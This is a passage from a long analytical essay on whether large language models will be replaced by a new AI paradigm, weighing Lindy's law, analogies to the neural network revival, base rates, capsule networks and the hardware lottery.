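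The rule has a sensible idea behind it, though it sounds like numerology. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago, according to a sign beside it. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should not expect it to erupt within the hour, but might expect it to if the last eruption was ten minutes ago. Alexander recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that a forecaster who understands the process should use that understanding instead.

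He also describes Lindy's law there as a statement about how long things last "on average", but that is not quite the rule he uses. Under the formula above, the average wait is infinite because a few things last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, starts from the average instead and derives a distribution with a thinner tail. If the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance of lasting another $t$ years becomes $(a/(a+t))^2$. The median wait for the transformer's successor drops from nine years to under four, and the time by which a successor has a 25% chance of arriving drops from three years to less than a year and a half. His slip in wording doesn't harm his argument, but the numbers depend heavily on which version of the law one picks.

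### Moving the dates

The starting date matters even more. The table applies Alexander's rule to several dates that somebody could reasonably choose.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 0.7 years | 2 years |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
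| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 4.7 years | 14 years |
| Deep learning on Alexander's dating, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Backpropagation in *Nature*, 1986 | 40 years | 13.3 years | 40 years |
| The standard model neuron, 1960 | 66 years | 22 years | 66 years |

Alexander dates the transformer from the paper that introduced it, but deep learning from when it began to work well, decades after researchers had invented most of it. If we date both from their invention, deep learning began in 1986 at the latest, and the 25% point moves from five years to thirteen. If we date both from when they took over, ChatGPT and AlexNet are the natural starting points, and the waits are shorter than his. His conclusion holds under either dating for a change of the size LeCun describes, but under only one of them for a change as big as deep learning itself.

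As the table shows, Alexander and Brooks appear to disagree about how soon change will come mostly because they are talking about different units. By the rule, a model neuron that has lasted 66 years has only a 13% chance of losing its place in the next ten, which is close to Brooks's prediction of no clear winner by 2036.

The support vector machine provides a test of the rule, and the forecasts look reasonable whether the method is dated from 1995 or from 1992, when Vapnik and two colleagues published an early version. With the 1995 date, the method was ten years old in 2005, so a forecaster that year would have given it one chance in four of being displaced by 2008 and an even chance by 2015. Neural networks overtook it in computer vision in 2012, and the forecast chance of displacement by then was 7/17, or 41%. With the 1992 date, the even chance moves to 2018 and the chance by 2012 falls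 to 35%.

This is a weak test, though, because it uses a single case, which we chose knowing that the method's lead had ended. A rule like this, based only on age, also gives the lowest chance of a change just before the change happens. At the end of 2011, when the support vector machine was sixteen years old, the rule gave it a 1/17 chance, about 6%, of losing its lead within a year. A vision researcher who had noticed the contest wins of Schmidhuber's group, or the lack of progress on ImageNet, had better evidence than the method's age.

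The method that won in 2012 had also been around since the 1980s. In this case the rule estimated when an existing rival would take over, whereas Alexander wants to know when someone will develop a new paradigm. If the next paradigm already exists in a laboratory, three years is believable. If nobody has thought of it yet, Brooks's estimate of ten to twenty years from a new idea to a solid demonstration seems a better guide than the age of the transformer.

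### Whether a successor would start where LLMs stop

A new method also has to mature. Alexander notes that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but says that companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computers, so any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly train it at full size. If LLMs stop improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try out proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, at the same rate.

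He is probably right about the computers, if chips designed for current methods also suit the new one. AlexNet relied on chips and data that already existed. Brooks objects to such hopes, arguing that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing. Linux began in 1991, for example, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. But Brooks is describing how slowly customers change their habits, which has little bearing on how soon a company could train a capable model.

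Existing data would be harder to reuse. In his lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that world models will have to learn from video, audio, scientific measurements and other noisy material that LLM developers tend to ignore. Even the world's largest collection of cleaned-up text would give a company only a modest head start.

The stock of proposals is an even weaker point. Alexander also says that the leading companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, the proposals will be largely untested when the companies need them. Neural networks were ready for ImageNet only because a few groups had persisted with them. LeCun's company has raised more than $1 billion, so today's rivals to LLMs do have funding, but that sum is small compared with what the industry spends on LLMs.

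The closest precedent for "a few months of confusion" is the slowdown reported in late 2024, which reasoning models soon ended. It supports Alexander's claim for changes to the training recipe, but the evidence from larger changes is mixed. Progress on ImageNet did not continue at the same rate, but nearly stalled for two years before AlexNet's sudden leap. Alexander's essay on sigmoids describes the opposite outcome, in which progress stopped. Aircraft set new speed records through three or four generations of engine, until the last one reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. That record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

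### Are reasoning models still LLMs?

Companies make reasoning models by giving an LLM further training with reinforcement learning, but people disagree about whether the result is a new paradigm.

In a comment on Alexander's essay, one Astral Codex Ten reader wrote that LLMs are intrinsically limited but that "current AIs are no longer LLMs". LeCun similarly says that a system that searches through many options is not a pure LLM. On this view, the skeptics were right that LLMs would not be enough, and the companies quietly replaced LLMs. In another discussion on the blog, a commenter called the scratchpad and the reinforcement of good reasoning "kind of trivial hacks" and guessed that AGI might be fewer than ten such steps away. On that view, the skeptics were wrong, because LLMs learned to reason with a little help. Alexander's tree fits both views, since it lists extended reasoning as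 a landmark discovery but places it on the same line of descent as the transformer.

Calling reasoning models a new paradigm or ordinary LLMs doesn't change what they can do. But a skeptic who calls them a new paradigm has to accept that one arrived without noticeable delay, which Alexander says could happen again. A proponent who calls them ordinary LLMs has to explain what wouldn't count as an ordinary LLM. The same dispute is already forming about continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its weights after release. Alexander's readers disagree about whether this needs a new architecture or whether companies merely lack a commercial reason to pursue it.

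### The Riemann proof as a hybrid

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, because it needed both a neural network and a symbolic program, which do different jobs. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof has hundreds of steps, and language models tend to fill the gaps between them with plausible filler. Lean, a symbolic proof checker that Buzzard has championed for years, addresses this fault by rejecting any step that does not follow.

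Four months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof that would fill about 60,000 ordinary pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge released it only as Lean code, with no paper, so confidence in it came from machine checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. He ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so an LLM operated the symbolic program that was checking an LLM's work.

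Proponents can say that a general-purpose LLM helped to find the argument and that Lean only checked it, since Lean had existed for more than a decade without producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses the role of Lean, which he describes as a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", and of months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He adds that Claude could draw on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built over years. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little else.

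"Solving system" probably overstates Lean's role, since its main job is to check proofs. But checking can also guide a search. If Lean rejected Claude's steps many thousands of times and Claude tried again each time, Lean did much to shape the proof. Claude's smaller result on the zeta function in August seems to have depended less on Lean. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied Claude's findings directly, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version in parallel. The comparison with Deep Blue also fits Lean and Mathlib better than Claude, which can do many things besides mathematics. Marcus is more convincing when he says that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but hard to achieve in fields like medicine or business.

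The proof is consistent with what LeCun had already said about LLMs. In Seoul on 12 October, less than six weeks before the proof appeared, he said that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that most information about the real world is much less predictable. The Chinese outlet IT之家 relayed his remarks from a Korea Herald report in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

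### Fixing the definition first

Mathematicians avoided a similar quarrel over whether the proof was correct because they had agreed on how to check it beforehand. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that eight days before the release, Buzzard had posted four questions, asking whether the formal statement matched the informal one, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities worked through the list in a day. They isolated the formal statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

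Forecasters have tried to do the same for the transformer. On the prediction market Manifold, *Is attention all you need?* tracks a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Traders have had to ask whether hybrids count. The criteria for another Manifold question, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, cover some borderline cases in advance. A mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, would not count as a new architecture, but a diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it, could. Criteria like these can settle an argument about transformers, but they would miss LeCun's revolution if his world models use transformers. They would also miss Marcus's, because Lean is a separate program outside the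 network.

A definition that covers all these cases would name a task and a component in advance, and count a paradigm as new if the best system at that task no longer has the component. LLMs have been replaced at a task when the best system did not start by learning to predict text, and deep learning has been replaced when the best system does not rely on backpropagation through many layers. By this standard, reasoning models are a new way of building LLMs, and neither side can claim that they are more than that.

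A hybrid should also be tested by removing the hand-written part and measuring how much worse the system does with the same computing power and human help. If Claude could find proofs like Alpöge's without Lean, and people merely took longer to check them, Lean was a convenience. If it could not find them at all, Marcus was right that mathematics needs symbols as well as networks, though deep learning would still produce much of the proof. Nobody has published that comparison for the Riemann hypothesis. It would be much easier to run on the next hard theorem, with both sides agreeing beforehand on how large a drop in performance would count.

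## How much one famous reversal can prove

Scaling proponents use the neural network revival to discount claims that deep learning is reaching its limits, and skeptics use it to warn that something else may displace deep learning. Both argue by analogy from a single case, which people remember because of how it ended.

### When an analogy supports a forecast

An argument by analogy infers that a case we know less about (the target) will turn out the same way as a case whose outcome we know (the source). Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument, because irrelevant similarities are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" works among swans exactly as "has the same length as" works among line segments: if A matches B and B matches C, then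 A matches C. Swans of the same colour usually live in groups, but this similarity gives us no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do.

In an influential 1966 account, Mary Hesse set three conditions for a scientific analogy. The two cases, a source and a target, must share observable features. Those features must be causally connected to the outcome in the source. And the target must not have been shown to lack a property or cause that was essential in the source. Physicists, for example, made progress by treating heat as a flowing fluid, but the analogy failed the third condition once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

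These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to the thirteenth, only that they went together.

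Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, therefore proposes two looser conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source, whether by a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. Which differences are critical depends on the connection, and an extra similarity can weaken an argument. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the analogy gives better support for life on ancient Mars because cold hinders life.

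People who invoke the revival tend to dwell on the confident experts, the stubborn minority and the mockery. By Bartha's first condition, these matter only if they affected the outcome. Neural networks won in 2012 because they could learn useful features and because the data and graphics processors they needed had become available. Similar attitudes in the field today are therefore not evidence for either side. A proponent of deep learning has to show that today's models also lack something that more data, computation or engineering can supply. A skeptic who expects a neglected rival to take over has to show that the rival can do the job and that what it still needs is likely to become available.

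An analogy can also be used more modestly, to show that an idea is worth testing. Darwin wrote that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that this was enough to justify testing the idea against the facts. The revival easily supports this kind of conclusion. A single case shows that a field can dismiss a method that later succeeds, so it is worth paying a few people to work on unfashionable ideas. Estimating how likely a particular idea is to succeed requires much more evidence.

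### How much analogies help forecasters

Decision makers often find one analogy that suits them and stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In February 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

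Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tell that story and then test a more disciplined method. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already happened. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from the government, and in another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Each description listed three to six possible outcomes. Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, wrote down the similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which possible outcome its result matched. The researchers then followed a fixed rule and used the outcome of the analogy each expert had rated most similar as the forecast.

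The 106 unaided forecasts were right 32% of the time and the 97 forecasts from structured analogies 46%, compared with 28% for guessing. Structured analogies did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts, but the margins varied widely. Their accuracy was 92% against 50% for the dam, and 8% against zero for a hostile takeover. Experience with conflicts in general did not help. Experts overrode their own analogies in 22 cases and were right in 25% of them. The rule would have been right in 45%.

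The results by number of analogies bear most directly on the revival, because they suggest that a single analogy improves forecasts very little. Experts who tried the method but could think of no analogy were right 34% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one, a difference too small to mean much with about fifty forecasts in each group. Those who thought of two or more were right 56% of the time, and 60% if they also had direct experience of the closest one.

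The experiment does not show why several analogies are better. The researchers did not assign experts to the groups at random, and someone who can recall three similar disputes may simply know more about disputes. The benefit may also come from having several cases to choose from, since the rule used only the most similar analogy, and accuracy fell to about 40% when Green and Armstrong counted all of an expert's analogies. They also warn that eight conflicts are a small sample, and forecasting a dispute that ends within months is very different from forecasting the future of a technology. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) later found that structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgement.

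Moore's law, steam power and aircraft speed records could also serve as analogies for deep learning, and they lead to different forecasts from one another. A forecaster who followed Green and Armstrong's method would have to write down how each differs from deep learning before picking one. Advocates on both sides usually pick an analogy first and consider the differences afterwards.

### The approaches that did not come back

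The revival is also subject to a selection effect, because the cases we remember are not a fair sample of all cases. If twenty methods fell out of favour and one returned, its champions would win prizes, give lectures and tell interviewers about the years when it was dismissed. The champions of the other nineteen would retire or change fields, and hardly anyone would ask them about their methods. Someone who then tried to recall a method experts had dismissed would think of the one that came back, and might conclude that dismissed methods usually return.

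Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that every decade has seen a heated competition between ideas, until "a switch flips" and everyone converges on one. If he is right, losing ideas in AI must outnumber winning ones. He also said that anyone who had predicted in 2011 that deep learning would soon be on front pages would have seemed to be "smoking something really strong".

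An article from Air Street Press, which belongs to an investment firm, lists recent near misses. They include federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without the data leaving them; neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network; quantum machine learning; and attempts to revive symbolic AI for complex reasoning. Another is neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's low energy use and have absorbed billions of dollars with little practical result. According to the article, most of these ideas were elegant in theory but hard to scale up, and cheaper methods were good enough.

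The list is weak evidence of permanent failure, because a similar list drawn up in 2003 would have included neural networks. None of these ideas is more than a few decades old, and some may yet return. People at the time are not good at telling which ones will. Air Street found the first discussion of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer on the website Hacker News. Some readers thought the paper would be out of date within months, and one asked what it could do for capsule networks, a rival idea that has since faded.

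The closest thing to a base rate comes from The Economist, which in 2024 traced technologies through the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which excitement gives way to a "trough of disillusionment" and then a slow recovery. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies completed the cycle. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never recovered.

The estimate of a four in ten chance of recovery is probably too high for most unpopular ideas. Gartner tracks technologies that were already famous enough to interest its business clients, and many AI methods never get that far. Neural networks did, in the boom of the late 1980s, so the figure suits them better than ideas that never had a boom. The estimate also depends on what counts as rising again. Nobody has listed all the AI methods that researchers dismissed and checked what became of each one, so the true rate for AI methods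 in general could be 2% or 30%.

Even people who know the base rate may not use it. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a course for Israeli schools. His team members estimated that preparing their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced of them to think of similar projects. He recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, which he had known even when he made his own estimate. The project took eight years.

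### Hinton's capsule networks

Hinton later proposed capsule networks, an idea that his colleagues dismissed and that has not worked out so far. He described it to Andrew Ng in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, an undated recording for a DeepLearning.AI course. An ordinary unit in a neural network produces one number. A capsule is a small group of units that together describe one thing, such as a mouth, by its position, size, orientation and other properties. To decide whether a mouth and a nose belong to the same face, the network compares each capsule's prediction of what the whole face should look like. If the predictions agree, the face is probably there, because so many numbers would be unlikely to match by chance.

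In the version that Hinton published with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017, capsule $i$ holds a list of numbers $u_i$ and multiplies it by learned weights $W_{ij}$ to make a prediction, or vote, for capsule $j$ in the layer above. Capsule $j$ combines the votes:

$$v_j=g\Big(\sum_i c_{ij}\,W_{ij}u_i\Big)$$

The function $g$ keeps the length of $v_j$ below one, so the length can represent the probability that the thing is in the picture. The coefficients $c_{ij}$ set how much capsule $i$ contributes to capsule $j$. The network recalculates them for every image over a few rounds, each time strengthening the connections whose votes agree with $v_j$. In theory, this lets it represent a picture as a hierarchy of parts and wholes, and recognise a face from a new angle without having seen thousands of examples.

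Capsule networks matched the best results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with fewer parameters than a comparable convolutional network. Commentators called them an "amazing breakthrough", and many researchers took up the idea. But *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best variant reached only 60% accuracy on ImageNet, when leading convolutional networks and transformers were reaching 90% or more.

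To find out why, Mitterreiter and colleagues tested 121 capsule network designs on small images. The hierarchy of parts and wholes did not appear. In a typical five-layer network, capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two targets on average, more or less regardless of the image. By the fourth layer, only about six of the sixteen capsules were active. The researchers trace this partly to an error signal that shrinks as it passes down through the layers, and conclude that capsule networks most likely cannot scale beyond toy problems.

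A capsule enthusiast could answer that a shrinking error signal also held back deep networks in the 1990s, until better starting weights and a simpler unit dealt with it. Hinton told Synced (2021) that his group had expected capsules to be easy to get working with labelled data, but had then switched to learning without labels. Still, capsule networks have faced fewer outside obstacles than the neural networks of 1995, because ImageNet and fast graphics processors were available from the start.

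Vision researchers were wrong to doubt that neural networks' success with digits would carry over to photographs, but the same doubt about capsule networks would so far have been right. Hinton championed both approaches, both did well on MNIST, and both met with disbelief, so none of these facts can distinguish an approach like AlexNet from one like capsule networks.

### The chance that a dismissed approach will succeed

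The effect of expert opinion is easier to see with numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of new approaches to AI are capable, meaning that they would work well if somebody developed them properly. Experts dismiss 90% of those that are not capable, but they also dismiss 60% of those that are. Out of 1,000 approaches:

| | Experts dismiss | Experts accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
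| Capable | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not capable | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

Of the 885 approaches that the experts dismiss, 30 (about 3.4%) are capable, compared with about 17% of those they accept. Their opinion is therefore still useful, even though they reject most of the capable approaches.

Suppose we conclude from the revival that expert dismissal carries no information. Experts then dismiss capable and incapable approaches at the same rate, so a dismissed approach is as likely to be capable as any other. Its chance goes back up to 5% but no higher, because discrediting the critics removes evidence against an idea without adding evidence for it.

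For dismissal to count in an idea's favour, experts would have to reject good ideas more often than bad ones. If we swap the two rates, so that they dismiss 90% of the capable approaches and 60% of the others, a dismissed approach still has only a 7.3% chance of succeeding.

The revival is far from enough to show that experts are like this. It adds one case to the top left cell of the table, a capable approach that experts dismissed. The fairly useful experts in the example produce thirty such cases, so we should expect a spectacular mistake from them. To find out how useful experts' judgement is, we would also need to know how often they dismiss approaches that are no good, and we can't learn that from the history of neural networks.

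The starting figure matters more than the experts' judgment. If 40% of approaches were capable, as an optimist might infer from The Economist's estimate, dismissal by the same experts would lower an approach's chance only to 31%. Positive evidence also matters more. With a starting figure of 5%, a dismissed approach has a 3.4% chance. If it then passes a small test that 80% of capable approaches pass and only 10% of the others do, its chance rises to 22%, whereas completely discrediting its critics would only return it to 5%. Even at 22%, the approach could easily fail, as capsule networks show.

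### The same arithmetic for a wall claim

The calculation works in the same way when the experts are predicting that deep learning will stall. It is simplest in terms of odds and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

$$\text{odds after the evidence}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

These numbers are invented too. Suppose that, before hearing from any critic, we put the chance of a wall in the next few years at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. A well-known critic then says that a wall is near. If such critics say this 60% of the time when a wall is near and 20% of the time when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 9 to 7, and the probability of a wall rises to 56%.

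A scaling proponent now reminds us of the people who wrote off neural networks. We decide that critics of this kind raise false alarms just under 35% of the time, not 20% as we had thought. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to its square root, about 1.73, so two independent announcements would now be as strong as one was before. The probability of a wall is then 43%. If we decide that critics make the same announcement whether or not a wall is near, the ratio is 1 and the probability returns to its starting value of 30%.

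| How we treat the critic's announcement | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 3 | 56% |
| Half the weight | 1.73 | 43% |
| Worthless | 1 | 30% |

So even if the proponent's argument succeeds completely, it only removes the announcement as evidence, and the 30% stays the same. Many people who cite the revival seem to want more. They go from "these critics are unreliable" to "there is no wall", which would require evidence that progress will continue.

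Such evidence comes from the past decade, when critics claimed that deep learning was hitting a wall and further progress proved them wrong. Those failed claims show that critics often raise false alarms, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The progress itself is also a reason to choose a prior below 30%. The 1990s affect only the likelihood ratio, and only slightly.

The neural network revival is a reason to give less weight to critics' judgment, but it doesn't weaken claims that rest on data. For example, an estimate of how much text is left to train on is as reliable as the data behind it, whoever makes it.

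### From ridicule to truth

In the interview with Ng, Hinton said he was back in the state he was used to, really believing in an idea that nobody else believed. The idea was capsules, and conferences were rejecting all his papers about them. He advised students not to worry when others call their work nonsense. He said that if you think your idea is good and other people think it is complete rubbish, "that's the sign of a really good idea".

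Hinton gave an example of experts dismissing an idea that later turned out well. When he and Radford Neal first worked out their approach to variational methods, which approximate calculations that are too hard to do exactly, a former student showed it to two experts. They replied that its author was either drunk or stupid. Neural networks also turned out well, but Hinton was defending capsules when he gave this example, and they have not yet had the same success.

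Hinton's story of vindication has the same gap as the wider argument. When he recalled his Edinburgh years for Mitchell, he named only two exceptions to the general scorn: David Willshaw, who had built a network memory of his own, and Aaron Sloman, a more sympathetic visitor. This shows that Hinton held on to a correct belief under pressure, but the reasons to believe it came later, from speech recognition and ImageNet, and not from the pressure itself.

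Hinton's rule is easier to defend as advice about what to work on. If an idea is good and everyone else thinks it is rubbish, nobody else is working on it, so the person who succeeds will have made much more of a difference. Ridicule can make being right more valuable without making it more likely. The rule also starts with an idea that *you* think is good, and the opinion of someone like Hinton is worth something. He also argues for persistence on the grounds that your intuitions are either good or not. If they are good you should follow them, and if they are not, "it doesn't matter what you do". But somebody with bad intuitions could still have a useful career by borrowing a colleague's idea.

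Strong conviction isn't much of a guide either. In a companion study of conflicts, described in INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, Green and Armstrong found that experts' confident forecasts were right 28% of the time and their hesitant ones 41%. With 68 forecasts in one group and 35 in the other, the difference could be chance, but the figures don't support the idea that confident people know more.

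Marcus makes Hinton's argument from the other side of the debate. *Satya Nadella and the three stages of scientific truth* (Marcus, 2024) tells the story of his 2022 essay as a play in three acts. In the first, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people ridicule him. In the second, leaders such as Amodei oppose him. In the third, the truth becomes self-evident when Nadella remarks in November 2024 that scaling laws "are not physical laws" but observations, like Moore's law. Marcus credits Schopenhauer with the idea that every truth passes through these three stages.

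Schopenhauer probably never said the line about the three stages of truth. Shallit (2005), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and The Three Stages of Truth*, searched his writings and consulted specialists without finding it. In 1818 Schopenhauer wrote, more gloomily, that truth gets only one brief celebration of victory between a long period in which people condemn it as paradoxical and another in which they disparage it as trivial. Shallit found people invoking the three stages to defend evolution, but also to defend Holocaust denial and to argue against vaccines. In 1996 the parapsychologist Dean Radin assigned dates to the stages, saying that research on the paranormal had left the stage of "impossible" around 1985 and that critics would begin to admit it was true around 2000.

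The saying seems to work because people apply it backwards. They start with accepted truths and can often find someone who once laughed at them, but most of the ideas people have laughed at went nowhere. Shallit quotes the historian of science Michael Shermer, who points out that people laughed at the Wright brothers but also at the Marx Brothers.

Marcus's essay also goes too far in assigning Nadella to the third stage. Nadella made the same point about scaling laws as Marcus, but he said that there was a debate about whether scaling had hit a wall and that some skepticism was healthy. He did not say that the wall had arrived, and the progress of the next two years makes it hard to call the wall self-evident now. The ridicule Marcus received is not evidence for or against his view.

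Gary Marcus's position shows why it is hard to draw any simple rule from the revival. He is a confident critic of neural networks, like the experts who were wrong about them, but he also belongs to a mocked minority, like the researchers who were right. Someone could therefore cite 2012 as a reason either to discount him as a confident critic or to believe him as a member of a mocked minority.

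## Limits of principle and limits of resources, then and now

In the 1990s many researchers concluded that networks with many layers could not learn to recognize images, but the main obstacles turned out to be shortages of data, computation and engineering. If any lesson of the revival applies today, it is most likely this one, because the shortages, unlike the mockery of neural networks, helped decide the outcome. If the faults critics now find in LLMs also come from such shortages, more of all three should fix them.

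A limit of principle is one that no amount of data, computation or engineering would remove, while a limit of resources holds only at a given level of them. Minsky and Papert proved the clearest limit of principle in this history, that a single layer of weights cannot compute "exclusive or". The proof still holds, however fast the computer, but it does not cover a network with a second layer, so even a proven limit applies only to a particular design.

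LLMs have a similar limit. A transformer does a bounded amount of calculation for each word it produces, so it cannot complete an arbitrarily long calculation before producing the next word, whatever it has learned. Reasoning models get around this by writing out the intermediate steps.

### What removed the old limits

Hinton blamed slow computers, small datasets and a few design mistakes. The design mistakes cost almost nothing to fix. Developing the computers and data would have been hugely expensive for researchers, but other people had already paid for it. Chip companies developed graphics processors for games and animation, and sales to gamers paid for each new generation. People put photographs on the web to show them to one another. ImageNet took its 14 million pictures from the web, though Fei-Fei Li's team had to pay for the labels.

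Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train notable models in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It estimates that LeCun's 1998 digit reader took $2.8\times10^{12}$ FLOP and AlexNet took $4.7\times10^{17}$, about 168,000 times as much. AlexNet trained for five to six days, so its two graphics cards must have done about $10^{12}$ operations a second. At that speed, they could have trained the 1998 network in about three seconds.

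Ordinary progress in chips explains only part of that jump. If speed doubled every 18 months, it rose about 600-fold in fourteen years. That leaves a factor of almost 300 to explain, most of which probably came from switching to a kind of chip that suited the work.

Some other entries in Epoch's list don't fit the view that researchers were simply waiting for more powerful computers. A convolutional network trained in 2004 at New York University, where LeCun then worked, used about $10^{12}$ operations, a third of what his digit reader had used six years earlier. Computers had become much faster in the meantime, but the project didn't use the extra power. Two statistical language models of June 2007, which ran on 400 and 1,500 processors, each used more computation than AlexNet would five years later. So some people had enough computing power for AlexNet by 2007, but they were using it for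 something else.

Computation was not sufficient either. In July 2012, less than three months before AlexNet, Google published a network that had learned to detect cats, among other things, from unlabelled images. By Epoch's estimate it used slightly more computation than AlexNet, but it did not persuade vision researchers. AlexNet was trained on labelled images, had a design suited to images and was entered in a contest that its critics respected.

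### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, gave a name to the part that luck played. She says that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example of an idea that lost is the programmable computer Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough. A century later, engineers built working computers from vacuum tubes, which others had developed for radio and radar.

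Neural networks are her main example. A network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which is easy to do in parallel. An ordinary processor (CPU) is designed to carry out any sequence of instructions and fetches its data through a single narrow channel to the memory, so when it runs a large network, its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. A graphics processor has many simple units that work at once, because a game has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels in a fraction of a second. Hooker illustrates the difference with the cat network, which needed 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics processors.

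People had seen the need for parallel machines since the early 1980s, and several groups built chips for neural networks around 1990. Hooker says these projects ended because custom silicon cost too much to revise and there was no consumer market to spread the cost over. Many of the other unusual computers of the time were designed for symbolic AI. LISP and Prolog, AI's most popular programming languages, were also designed for it and made neural networks awkward to write. In her view, symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it suited the available computers and languages.

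She overstates the case when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. LeCun's seven-layer digit reader and Google's cat network both ran on CPUs. But CPUs made such work slow and expensive, which put most people off.

Hooker's warning concerns the present, when chip companies design hardware around neural networks after decades in which the available hardware did not suit them. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Designers therefore optimise for operations they are sure researchers will still need, above all multiplying large matrices. This makes deep learning cheaper and everything else relatively more expensive. A researcher with an unusual idea now competes with a method that has its own specialised hardware, whereas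 in 2000 both would have run on the same general-purpose computer.

Her example of a present-day loser is the capsule network. Its unusual steps, such as repeatedly comparing votes between layers, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Capsule networks therefore benefited less from the graphics processors of 2017 than their date suggests. The hardware mismatch can't be the whole explanation for their failure, since the hierarchy of parts and wholes did not appear even on small images, where speed matters less.

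The hardware lottery matters most for the skeptics' proposals that depart furthest from current deep learning. LeCun's world models consist of ordinary deep networks, so they run on the same chips as LLMs. A method built on the new kind of model neuron Brooks has in mind might need new chips, and nobody will pay for those until the method works.

### How proponents read the same facts

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out the opposite reading on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, though they end up closer to Hooker. On this reading, luck had little to do with deep learning's success. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that the methods that gain most from computation win in the end, and deep learning "won fair and square" because it kept improving on bigger machines. Concentrating on one kind of chip also lets everyone's improvements add up.

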